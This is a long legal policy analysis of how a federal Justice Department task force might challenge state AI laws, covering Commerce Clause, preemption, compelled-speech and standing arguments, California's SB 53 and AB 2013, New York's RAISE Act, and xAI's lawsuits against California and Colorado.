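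The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* cites, in support of the states, a 2025 Supreme Court decision upholding Texas's age checks for pornography sites. That was a free-speech case, so it helps the states only indirectly. The essay also notes that AI companies already adapt their products to the laws of different places.

A chatbot company can use location data to show a warning only to users in California, but retraining a large model for each state would be very expensive, and the developer of an open model can't control where people run it. The Commerce Clause argument is therefore stronger against laws that dictate how companies build models than against laws that require warnings or reports.

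California's law on frontier developers mainly requires reports. Bullock calls it a light transparency law and says every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocols it requires, so the added burden is small. The duty to publish also falls on large developers with significant revenue, according to Manatt, which weakens the argument about start-ups.

The order's complaint about a "patchwork" relates to a rule the Supreme Court has sometimes stated, that states may not subject the same activity to inconsistent regulations. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that this survives as a separate test, since companies in many states have always had to follow different rules. The Congressional Research Service thinks the pork case left open what happens when states impose conflicting requirements. If so, the department would have a much stronger case against two AI laws that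 a company cannot obey at the same time than against laws that only require different forms in different states.

Bullock concludes that the best-known state AI laws would probably survive a Commerce Clause challenge, although the Task Force might defeat a badly drafted one. Manatt rates the government's chances somewhat higher. It says that courts often defer to states under the *Pike* test, but that the test depends so heavily on facts that a case could last for years. But Manatt does not discuss *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which makes its account of the test too favorable to challengers.

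Some opponents of state regulation are already looking for a replacement legal argument. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes that courts ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union, which it distinguishes from the weaker complaint that a law burdens commerce. The proposal draws on an old Supreme Court opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, but the Task Force could not rely on the proposal until a judge accepted it as a distinct doctrine.

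### Preemption without a federal AI law

The order says that "existing Federal regulations" preempt some state AI laws but does not name any, as Ropes & Gray points out.

Express preemption requires a federal law that explicitly overrides state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the Airline Deregulation Act as an example of Congress imposing uniformity itself, but no such statute exists for AI in general.

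The department would also struggle to claim field preemption, which depends on thorough federal regulation, because the order it is defending describes the lack of a national standard as a problem.

The remaining type of preemption is conflict preemption. A company can usually obey a state AI law without breaking a federal one, so Ropes & Gray expects the administration to argue instead that state laws obstruct a federal goal. The department has to show that this goal comes from a statute or an authorized regulation.

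One possible argument is that the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive business practices preempts some state rules on AI outputs, an interpretation the order calls for the FTC to adopt. Ropes & Gray doubts this would work. Courts have not traditionally read the ban as displacing state law, and the FTC often works with states that enforce their own consumer protection laws alongside it.

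*Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, by legal scholar Bernard Bell, describes further obstacles. It appeared in Notice & Comment while the order was still a draft. Courts are supposed to presume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers, though they apply this presumption unevenly. They also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. And under the major questions doctrine, they hesitate to read a general statute as settling a question of major economic or political importance that it does not clearly address. Bell thinks Congress's rejection of the AI moratorium strengthens that last objection. The rejection adds only a little, because members can vote against a bill for many reasons.

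The argument could still work against a state law that conflicts with a specific federal statute. X, Elon Musk's social network, tried this against Minnesota's ban on certain election deepfakes, relying on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for much of what their users post. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a federal judge threw out that claim and left X's free-speech claim undecided. The department would have better prospects against a state AI rule for a product that federal law already regulates in detail.

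Bullock takes the absence of company lawsuits as a sign that the preemption argument is weak. If existing federal regulations clearly preempted an expensive state AI law, the affected companies could have sued without the Task Force, but in December 2025 he knew of no such lawsuit against the most notable laws. This was weaker evidence than it may seem, because Colorado's law had not yet taken effect. Still, preemption is the weakest of the main arguments against state AI laws in general, unless Congress or an authorized agency adopts new rules.

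### Safety reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits what a government can make people say, as well as what it can stop them from saying. It also protects companies, so a state that requires a developer to publish a safety report is regulating the developer's speech. Whether such a law survives a challenge depends largely on how strictly the court reviews it.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

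- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** covers required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

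Until recently, courts usually applied *Zauderer* to factual disclosures by businesses. The Supreme Court made this less certain in 2018, when it struck down a California law on what crisis pregnancy centers had to tell clients. It held that *Zauderer* did not apply, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies now argue that other required disclosures are controversial too.

Several Ninth Circuit rulings since then have gone against California. In 2024 the court blocked a law requiring social media companies to report how they handle content such as hate speech and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies take positions on heated political questions. The court suggested, however, that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. It also blocked a law requiring online services to assess the risks their products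 pose to children, because the law forced them to give opinions about harmful content. But in 2019 the court upheld a local rule requiring stores to warn customers about radio-frequency exposure from cell phones.

The first major test for AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their models. xAI, Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, but Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech because the summaries help people choose between competing models, according to a passage of his ruling quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

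California won at that stage even though Bernal did not apply *Zauderer*, the most lenient standard. He noted that the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising, and he chose *Central Hudson* instead. He found it too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win the case.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), a friend-of-the-court brief filed in July, urges the judges to treat the summaries as commercial speech and apply *Zauderer*. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case, expected a decision later in the year. The Supreme Court could also change the standard itself. Justice Clarence Thomas has written that it should reconsider *Zauderer*, as AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, notes.

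Challengers have a stronger argument against safety reporting laws under the First Amendment than under the Commerce Clause or federal preemption. A training-data summary is mostly factual, but a safety framework also contains judgments about which risks are serious and how well a company controls them. It therefore resembles the reports on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring.

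States can reply that a safety framework describes a company's own procedures, which makes it closer to the existing policies that the court suggested states could require companies to disclose. This argument is stronger when a law lets each company describe what it does in its own words, and weaker when the law tells companies which dangers to discuss and makes them say how likely each one is. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which could treat similar reports differently.

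### Whether a model's output is speech

Other state laws restrict what an AI system produces. Manatt expects the department to argue that a model's outputs are expressive speech, so rules on discrimination or accuracy restrict speech based on its content. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny. States would answer that they are regulating conduct and that any effect on speech is incidental. Manatt says some courts have begun to recognize expressive qualities in algorithmic outputs, but no clear line of decisions fully protects those outputs from safety or civil rights rules.

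The federal government's free-speech argument is most convincing against a law that controls what a chatbot may tell its users about politics or science. Users have an interest in receiving that information even if the chatbot has no free-speech rights, and the developer can argue that it shaped the answers. The argument is less convincing when an employer uses a model to score job applicants. A state that bans discriminatory hiring is regulating what the employer does with the score, even if the score itself consists of words or numbers.

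Courts have not settled how far states can regulate AI-generated images. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a federal court had blocked California's law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's had survived so far. Those laws involve political speech, which courts protect strongly. The trial judge in the dispute over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" did not decide the First Amendment question in his September ruling, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

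### Whether the United States can bring these claims

Companies regularly bring all of these claims, but it is less clear when the federal government may bring them on its own. It needs both standing, which requires an injury to the government itself, and a cause of action, which is a legal right to bring this kind of lawsuit. The department is preparing for such cases in general, with a new Civil Division branch whose work includes suing states that obstruct federal policies, according to Ropes & Gray.

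Preemption is the easiest claim for the United States to bring because the federal government has an interest in enforcing its own laws. In 2012, for example, it won much of its case against Arizona over state immigration rules that conflicted with federal statutes. In an AI case, it would first have to identify the federal law it was protecting.

A lawsuit over climate policy is testing whether the government can also sue under the dormant Commerce Clause. In May 2025 the department sued Vermont over a law that makes fossil fuel companies pay for damage from climate change. The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Vermont* lists the Commerce Clause and the Clean Air Act among the grounds for the suit.

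In the complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) based its standing on the federal government's sovereign interests, the government's property and finances, and the public's welfare. It based its right to sue partly on the courts' inherent power to grant equitable remedies. In a later brief, the department described the injuries as the taking of federal authority, harm to the general welfare, and direct financial loss.

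An opposing brief published by the environmental group NRDC (2026) argues that the government lacks standing on any of these grounds, that it has no cause of action, and that the case is premature. The parties were still submitting legal authorities to the court in May 2026, a year after the complaint. A federal win would help the Task Force, but the Vermont case is easier for the department than a challenge to a state AI law because the department can point to a major federal statute on air pollution.

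The department could also cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction that the federal government had obtained against railroad strikers who were obstructing interstate trains and the mail. It could argue that a burdensome AI law also obstructs interstate commerce. The comparison is loose, since the strikers were stopping trains and a disclosure law does not stop anyone from selling AI.

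Bell would bar the executive branch from bringing such claims against neutral state laws. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and he worries that a president could use lawsuits to impose a national policy that Congress never adopted. He suggests that courts dismiss these cases as political questions, meaning issues that belong to another branch of government. He would still let private companies bring the same claims, which he admits is unusual because courts normally refuse to decide a political question no matter who sues. Judges could avoid this problem by deciding a case on standing instead.

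Free-speech claims are the hardest for the federal government to bring itself. If California makes xAI publish something, the free-speech injury is to xAI, not the United States. The government could claim that the law harms the national economy or its AI policy, but those are not free-speech injuries.

In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), the federal government sued the city over police abuse. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and two neighboring states, held that the government had no implied authority to sue over violations of individuals' Fourteenth Amendment rights. The First Amendment applies to the states through the Fourteenth, so a state could use the same reasoning against a federal free-speech suit. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the decision, and Congress can authorize such suits by statute, as it did in 1994 for abuse by police departments.

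These obstacles give the department a reason to join companies' lawsuits. A company that must change its product or publish a report can bring its own free-speech claim, and the government can support it. Congress has given the attorney general an explicit right to intervene in some equal protection cases, but no such right in free-speech cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a state requires every AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a yearly safety plan if it offers a model to the state's residents. The plan must describe how the company tests for severe risks, who approves a new model, and what the company would do after an accident. The law covers ten companies, two of them based in the state, and each spends $2 million a year to comply. The law and its figures are hypothetical.

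The total cost is $20 million a year, of which companies from other states pay $16 million. That imbalance is not discrimination, because the same rule applies to all ten companies. The pork producers also conceded that California's law treated in-state and out-of-state farms alike, although outsiders paid most of the cost.

Under *Pike*, a court willing to weigh the two would compare the $20 million with the value of the safety information. For the smallest covered company, $2 million is 0.4% of revenue. In the pork case, by Perault and Ramaswamy's account, Chief Justice John Roberts considered a 9.2% cost increase worth $290 million to $348 million, and the law still survived. The burden here would be even smaller if companies already published most of the plan voluntarily. If the law added only $200,000 to each company's spending, the combined cost would be $2 million.

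A challenger would prefer to count the cost of complying in all 50 states. If each state required a different $2 million plan, one company would pay $100 million a year, or 20% of the smallest company's revenue. But companies could probably reuse most of the text. If the first plan cost $2 million and adapting it for each of the other 49 states cost $100,000, the total would be $6.9 million. The judge would be reviewing only one state's law and might not consider the costs of complying with the others.

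The other tests depend more on how the legislature writes the law than on its price.

| Test | Likely result for this law | A change that would help a challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The state wins, because all large developers have the same duty | Exempting the two local companies |
| Reach beyond the state | The state probably wins, because the duty depends on offering a model to its residents | Covering developers that never offer a model there but whose customers do |
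| Preemption | The state wins, because no federal law conflicts with the duty to publish | A valid federal disclosure standard that overrides state rules |
| Compelled speech | Uncertain, but the state has a good case if companies only describe their own procedures | Making companies estimate how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe |

Any of the ten companies could sue, because each has to spend $2 million and publish a document it might not have written otherwise. The law imposes neither requirement on the United States, so to bring its own case, the federal government would have to persuade the judge that harm to interstate commerce or national AI policy is an injury to the government itself.

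## January to March 2026: which state laws were expected to be challenged

The Task Force challenged no state AI law in court during its first three months. Baker Botts attributed this partly to the order's requirement that the Commerce Department first identify laws to refer to the Justice Department. The Commerce evaluation was due on March 11, and until then lawyers and members of Congress tried to predict or influence its contents.

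The Justice Department gave no reason for the delay. In early March it referred S&P Global to Bondi's memo and declined further comment. The memo does not require the Task Force to wait for the Commerce Department, and the order allows it to challenge laws that Commerce never lists, so the wait was a choice. On April 24 the department asked to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, although Commerce had still published nothing.

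The laws' effective dates may partly explain the delay. Colorado's law was not due to take effect until June 30, 2026, and New York's law on frontier developers not until 2027. Judges can dismiss a challenge as premature if nobody has had to obey the law yet. Suing early was also risky because if Commerce then left the law off its list, the state could have cited the omission in its defense. But neither reason fully explains why the department had not sued California, since two of the state's best-known AI laws took effect on January 1.

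### The missing Commerce evaluation

Baker Botts expected the evaluation to show how far the administration wanted to go. A short list of broad laws would have suggested a few test cases, while one with scores of narrower laws would have put most states at risk of a challenge.

Commerce had not published a list by March 11. Six weeks later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the evaluation. Commerce did not respond to Axios' questions, and a White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months. On April 29, Jenner & Block also noted that Commerce had not released a list. The evaluation was still unpublished on June 22, according to a commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom. The commentary was published by the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), which generally favors lighter regulation.

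AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* is almost certainly wrong to report that Commerce published the evaluation on March 11 and called several laws onerous, including Colorado's law and California's law on frontier developers. Three separate sources found no such document in the following months, and one of them had asked the department. March 11 was also the deadline in the order, so the wiki's editors may have assumed that the department met it.

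No established news organization appears to have reported the evaluation's release between late June and early December 2026. This lack of coverage is weaker evidence than the direct statements from April and June, but an official federal list of objectionable state laws would have been major news in the states it named and would have triggered the Federal Communications Commission's 90-day deadline.

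Axios suggested that the delay was partly because agencies had little time to devise new policies that would survive in court. The evaluation was especially difficult because the order required Commerce to identify laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. Listing a law on that ground would have committed the administration to a legal position before the Justice Department had argued it in court.

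### Who named which laws

Without an official list, officials' earlier statements were the best evidence of the administration's priorities. Trump named Colorado's law in the order, and the White House fact sheet criticized both Colorado and California.

Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, made more specific requests in a February 19 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, copied to Bondi. They asked Lutnick to include Colorado's law, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Local Law 144, a New York City ordinance on hiring software (Evans, 2026). They described these as examples. Both men were writing about their own states, so California's absence from the letter is weak evidence of whether they objected to its laws.

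Law firms expected the task force to challenge a longer list of laws. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) identified rules on bias testing, impact assessments and transparency as likely targets. Baker Botts named the RAISE Act and two California laws, SB 53 on frontier developers and AB 2013 on training data. It also mentioned laws on automated employment decisions, which include Illinois's HB 3773.

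Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at the private firm Hogan Lovells, told S&P Global that another Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, was among the most likely targets, along with Colorado's AI law. The Illinois act requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. It dates from 2008, long before the current wave of AI legislation.

| Law | Whom it covers | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 | Likeliest legal argument |
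|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 | Compelled speech |
| California AB 2013 | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California | None of its own; $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law | In force since January 1, 2026; appeal pending | Compelled speech |
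| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Compelled speech or the Commerce Clause |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers in Illinois | Remedies under state civil rights law, such as back pay and damages | In force since January 1, 2026 | Equal protection |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to hire or promote in the city | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones | City has enforced it since July 2023 | Equal protection |

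### The frontier laws in California and New York

California had the most to lose from a broad federal campaign. It had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new frontier model at release. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

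Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also bars retaliation against employees who report such dangers. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalties.

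A federal challenge would probably focus on the framework, because it contains a company's judgments as well as facts. The incident-reporting rules are easier for California to defend, because companies send the reports to a government office and mostly describe past events in them.

California's legislators made the law harder to challenge in two other ways. Companies can leave trade secrets out of the documents they publish, which weakens any claim that the state is taking their property. The state can also let a company meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. If the federal government adopted such a rule, a company might not face conflicting requirements, which would weaken the argument for preemption.

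A lawsuit against SB 53 would also divide the people who usually oppose state regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, concluded in October 2026 that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for frontier AI because the technology changes too quickly for more detailed rules to keep up.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. She had negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law, including the same revenue threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees these developers.

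Evans and Langworthy argued that the act would make New York "another de facto national regulator", which is a Commerce Clause argument that the law controls business in other states. In support, they quoted a passage covering any model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, but the passage came from an earlier version of the bill. They also complained about a yearly audit requirement that is not in the signed law. Their letter is good evidence that some Republicans wanted the administration to target the RAISE Act, but it does not reliably describe what the act does.

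The act's late start gave the Justice Department a reason to wait. Companies can sue before a law takes effect if they already have to spend money preparing for it. But many of the largest developers had to write similar documents for California anyway, so they would have trouble showing that New York's version added a large cost.

### The hiring laws in Illinois and New York City

Illinois's HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act, its main civil rights law. Employers may not use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and firing in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. They also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups, since where people live often correlates with race. They must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. A worker who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the Illinois Department of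 Human Rights.

The phrase "has the effect of" connects this law to the order. It makes an employer liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice leads to a worse outcome for a protected group, even if the employer intended no harm. In Colorado, the Justice Department argued that this liability pushes companies to discriminate in the other direction to even out the results. The same argument could apply in Illinois.

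A challenge to the Illinois law would be harder to win. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, as banning many employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. A judge who found such liability unconstitutional in the Illinois law would have trouble explaining why it is acceptable in the federal one. Preemption is also a weak argument, because Title VII expressly leaves room for state laws against job discrimination unless they require something it forbids.

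No federal official appears to have singled out HB 3773 in the first months of 2026. It was a plausible target because it resembled Colorado's law, but much of it extends a long-standing civil rights rule to AI. Colorado's original law went much further, imposing duties on developers as well as users.

New York City's ordinance is narrower still, though Evans and Langworthy named it. An employer that uses software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the software each year. The auditor compares how often it selects people of different sexes and races, including combinations such as Black women. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the software.

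The two congressmen complained that testing along these "intersectional lines" departs from long-standing discrimination law. But the ordinance requires only measurement and publication, and an employer can keep using a tool with uneven results if other laws allow it, so it is difficult to argue that the city forces anyone to discriminate. The order also covers "State AI laws" without defining the term, so Commerce would have had to decide whether a city ordinance counts.

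### What California requires companies to publish about training data

AB 2013 was the only one of these laws already in court when Bondi created the Task Force. Newsom signed it in September 2024. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or other content. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a guide from the newsletter Popular AI, the law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones, and has no minimum company size or general exemption for models that anyone can download. It exempts certain security, aviation and defense systems.

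The summary must address 12 topics. A developer has to identify the sources or owners of its datasets, estimate how much data they contain, and disclose whether it bought or licensed them. It must also disclose whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data, which is generated by software.

The law sets no penalty of its own. A legislative analysis identified California's unfair competition law as the likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI.

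OpenAI's summary shows how general these disclosures can be. The company groups its data into categories such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. An artist could not use this to find out whether the company trained on a particular drawing. Short summaries like this help California argue that the law imposes little burden, but they also give challengers a reason to doubt that the summaries help consumers choose between products.

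### xAI's lawsuit against the training-data law

xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that information about training data is valuable because competitors don't have it.

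The company made three constitutional claims. It argued that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, because a trade secret loses its value once it is public. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok, and the Fourteenth Amendment by being too vague for a company to know how much it must disclose.

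xAI's property and vagueness claims are in tension. As the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted, xAI acknowledges in its complaint that the law doesn't explain how detailed a "high-level" summary must be. If a few general paragraphs are enough to comply, a company may not have to reveal any secrets. xAI would reply that a company shouldn't have to risk an enforcement action to find out how much detail is required.

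On January 16, a week after Bondi created the Task Force, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data law. It told the court that the law would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to halt California's AI data disclosure law. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove that the law violated its free-speech rights or was otherwise unconstitutional, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). He later paused the rest of the case while xAI appealed.

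The ruling came a week before the Commerce evaluation was due. AB 2013 was an obvious candidate for the order's category of unconstitutional disclosure laws, but listing it would have contradicted a federal judge who had just found the constitutional case against it unconvincing. There is no evidence that the ruling delayed the evaluation.

### The appeal and the Justice Department's absence

xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It wants the appeals court to apply strict scrutiny instead of the more lenient test for commercial speech that Bernal used. In a second brief in September, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

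Bonta responded in July that facts to help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state's lawyers also argued that xAI had not identified a single trade secret the law would force it to publish. xAI has already posted a summary, and S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, says in its account of a brief supporting California that this caused no apparent harm to the company's business. That is a good answer to xAI's most dramatic predictions, but not to its free-speech claim, since a company can object to compelled speech that does it little harm.

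Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute also supported the state (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The institute argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. Because the institute defends free speech, its position shows that some free-speech advocates side with regulators on AI transparency.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad appeal ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could nullify many existing and future disclosure rules. SB 53 would be the most exposed, because federal courts in California must follow the Ninth Circuit. If the judges apply strict scrutiny to mostly factual summaries of training data, California will find it harder to defend safety frameworks that include a company's own judgments. A narrower ruling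 on xAI's trade secrets would matter less for SB 53, which lets companies withhold trade secrets.

The judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The question suggests she was worried about other disclosure laws too, though judges often press lawyers they end up siding with. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remained in force.

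The Justice Department had not intervened in the California lawsuit by late April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* reported that the Colorado case was the department's first intervention against state AI regulation, and coverage of the California appeal does not describe the federal government as a party. The department could have filed a friend-of-the-court brief with less publicity, but no report of one has emerged.

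The Justice Department's absence from xAI's lawsuit is striking because the case suited the order so well. xAI was already suing a Democratic-led state over a mandatory disclosure, and the department could have supported it from the Task Force's first week. Standing is the most likely explanation, since xAI's claims concern its own speech, property and right to fair notice. In Colorado, the department could rely on equal protection instead. But standing doesn't explain why the department didn't file a statement of interest in xAI's case.

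### What made a law a likely target

In early 2026, commentators based their predictions mostly on the content of the laws. They looked for rules that might change what a model tells its users, because the order objected to laws that alter "truthful outputs", and for rules that make companies publish information. They also considered how much a law affects companies in other states. By these standards, Colorado's law and California's two laws were strong candidates for a challenge.

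The department's later choices suggest that procedure mattered at least as much. In Colorado, it joined a lawsuit that xAI had already filed, so it did not have to bring the case alone. Jung pointed out that the department faces greater difficulties in cases it brings itself, and that each lawsuit can address only one law. xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the other state law that drew a federal filing in 2026. Few people had expected a challenge to such a law, since the order reflected some concern for child safety.

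But a company's lawsuit was not enough on its own, or the department would have joined the one in California too. Colorado had both a willing plaintiff and a law that Trump had criticized. SB 53 and the RAISE Act matter more to frontier developers than Colorado's law does, but a developer that challenged them would be attacking safety rules that resemble its own published policies. That would be hard to explain to customers, which may be one reason the department had no obvious case to join.

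### Whether Republican-led states got the same treatment

The White House tried to change AI bills in Republican-led states before they became law. Axios reported in April that officials were calling state legislators about bills the White House disliked, and described the approach as ad hoc. The Next Web (2026) described one state bill as modest by the standards of AI legislation but said the White House treated it as "existential".

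White House pressure on Republican legislators to stop AI bills served the same goal as suing. Republican legislators have more reason than Democrats to listen to a Republican White House, and stopping a bill takes less work than challenging a law. It also attracts less attention, so the lack of lawsuits against Republican-led states does not show that the administration was content with their AI policies.

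Texas is the most useful comparison because it also has a broad AI law, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The Justice Department's main objection to Colorado's law would therefore not apply in Texas, regardless of which party governed the state. Republican legislatures have also passed many laws on chatbots and children, and the order bars the White House from asking Congress to preempt lawful state protections for child safety.

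The laws that federal officials and members of Congress singled out in these months all came from places run by Democrats. The Justice Department made filings over laws in Colorado and Minnesota, which both had Democratic governors. Party may have influenced those choices, but two cases are too few to separate its effect from that of the laws' content, especially since xAI had sued over both laws.

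## April to June 2026: the intervention against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law

The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, when it asked to join xAI's two-week-old lawsuit against Colorado. The lawsuit challenged Senate Bill 24-205, the law on algorithmic discrimination that Trump had criticized in the order. Colorado replaced the law less than three weeks later, before it took effect or any judge ruled on whether it was constitutional.

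### What SB 24-205 required

The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about someone or are a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions are those about education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The law put duties on developers, which make such systems, and on deployers, which use them.

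Colorado's law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, age, disability or religion. The word "impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, which requires no intent to discriminate.

The law made an exception for companies that used a system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Another exception let companies test their own systems for bias.

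Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks résumés, and a retailer in Denver uses it to decide whom to interview. Under SB 24-205, the software company had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It also had to tell the retailer about those risks and how it had tested for them, and to publish a summary on its website. If it learned that the tool had probably discriminated against applicants, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its known customers.

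The retailer needed a risk management policy and had to assess the tool's impact every year, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's client alert *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The retailer also had to tell applicants it was using AI. Rejected applicants could correct wrong information about themselves and appeal, to a human reviewer if technically feasible.

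Suppose that 600 men and 400 women apply, and the tool selects 240 of the men (40%) and 100 of the women (25%) for interviews. That difference would be a warning sign, but it would not prove a violation. The retailer would have trouble defending the tool if it marked people down for employment gaps unrelated to how well they would do the job, but the difference might be lawful if the tool checked for a license that the job required.

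Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A developer that met the law's documentation requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise, according to Plural Policy's 2024 bill summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*. The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 30.

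### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser on April 9. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company made six constitutional claims and asked the court to stop Weiser from enforcing the law against it.

Two of the claims concern free speech. xAI argued that it expresses a point of view through its choices in training Grok, much as a video game designer does, and that it designs the chatbot to seek the truth without regard to political correctness. It said that preventing disparate impact would require it to retrain or restrict Grok and so promote Colorado's views on fairness. It also argued that the required disclosures about bias are compelled speech, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

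One weakness in this argument is that the law's duty of care covered only a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI's terms for ordinary users already ban high-stakes automated decisions about jobs, housing and loans. Its terms for business customers contain no explicit ban, and xAI said some of those customers use Grok to help make important decisions. The law would therefore have mainly affected how xAI sold Grok to businesses, although xAI said its consumer and business products use the same underlying model.

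xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, made two more claims under the dormant Commerce Clause. It argued that the law regulated business in other states by applying whenever an AI decision affected a Colorado resident, wherever that person was. It also argued that the cost of changing Grok nationwide far outweighed any local benefit, which it called speculative because legislators had included no findings that AI systems were discriminating.

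The law applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI acknowledged that it has customers there, which makes its case weaker than that of a company with no connection to the state. Its cost argument was also incomplete, because its passages on interstate commerce included no estimate of the cost of retraining.

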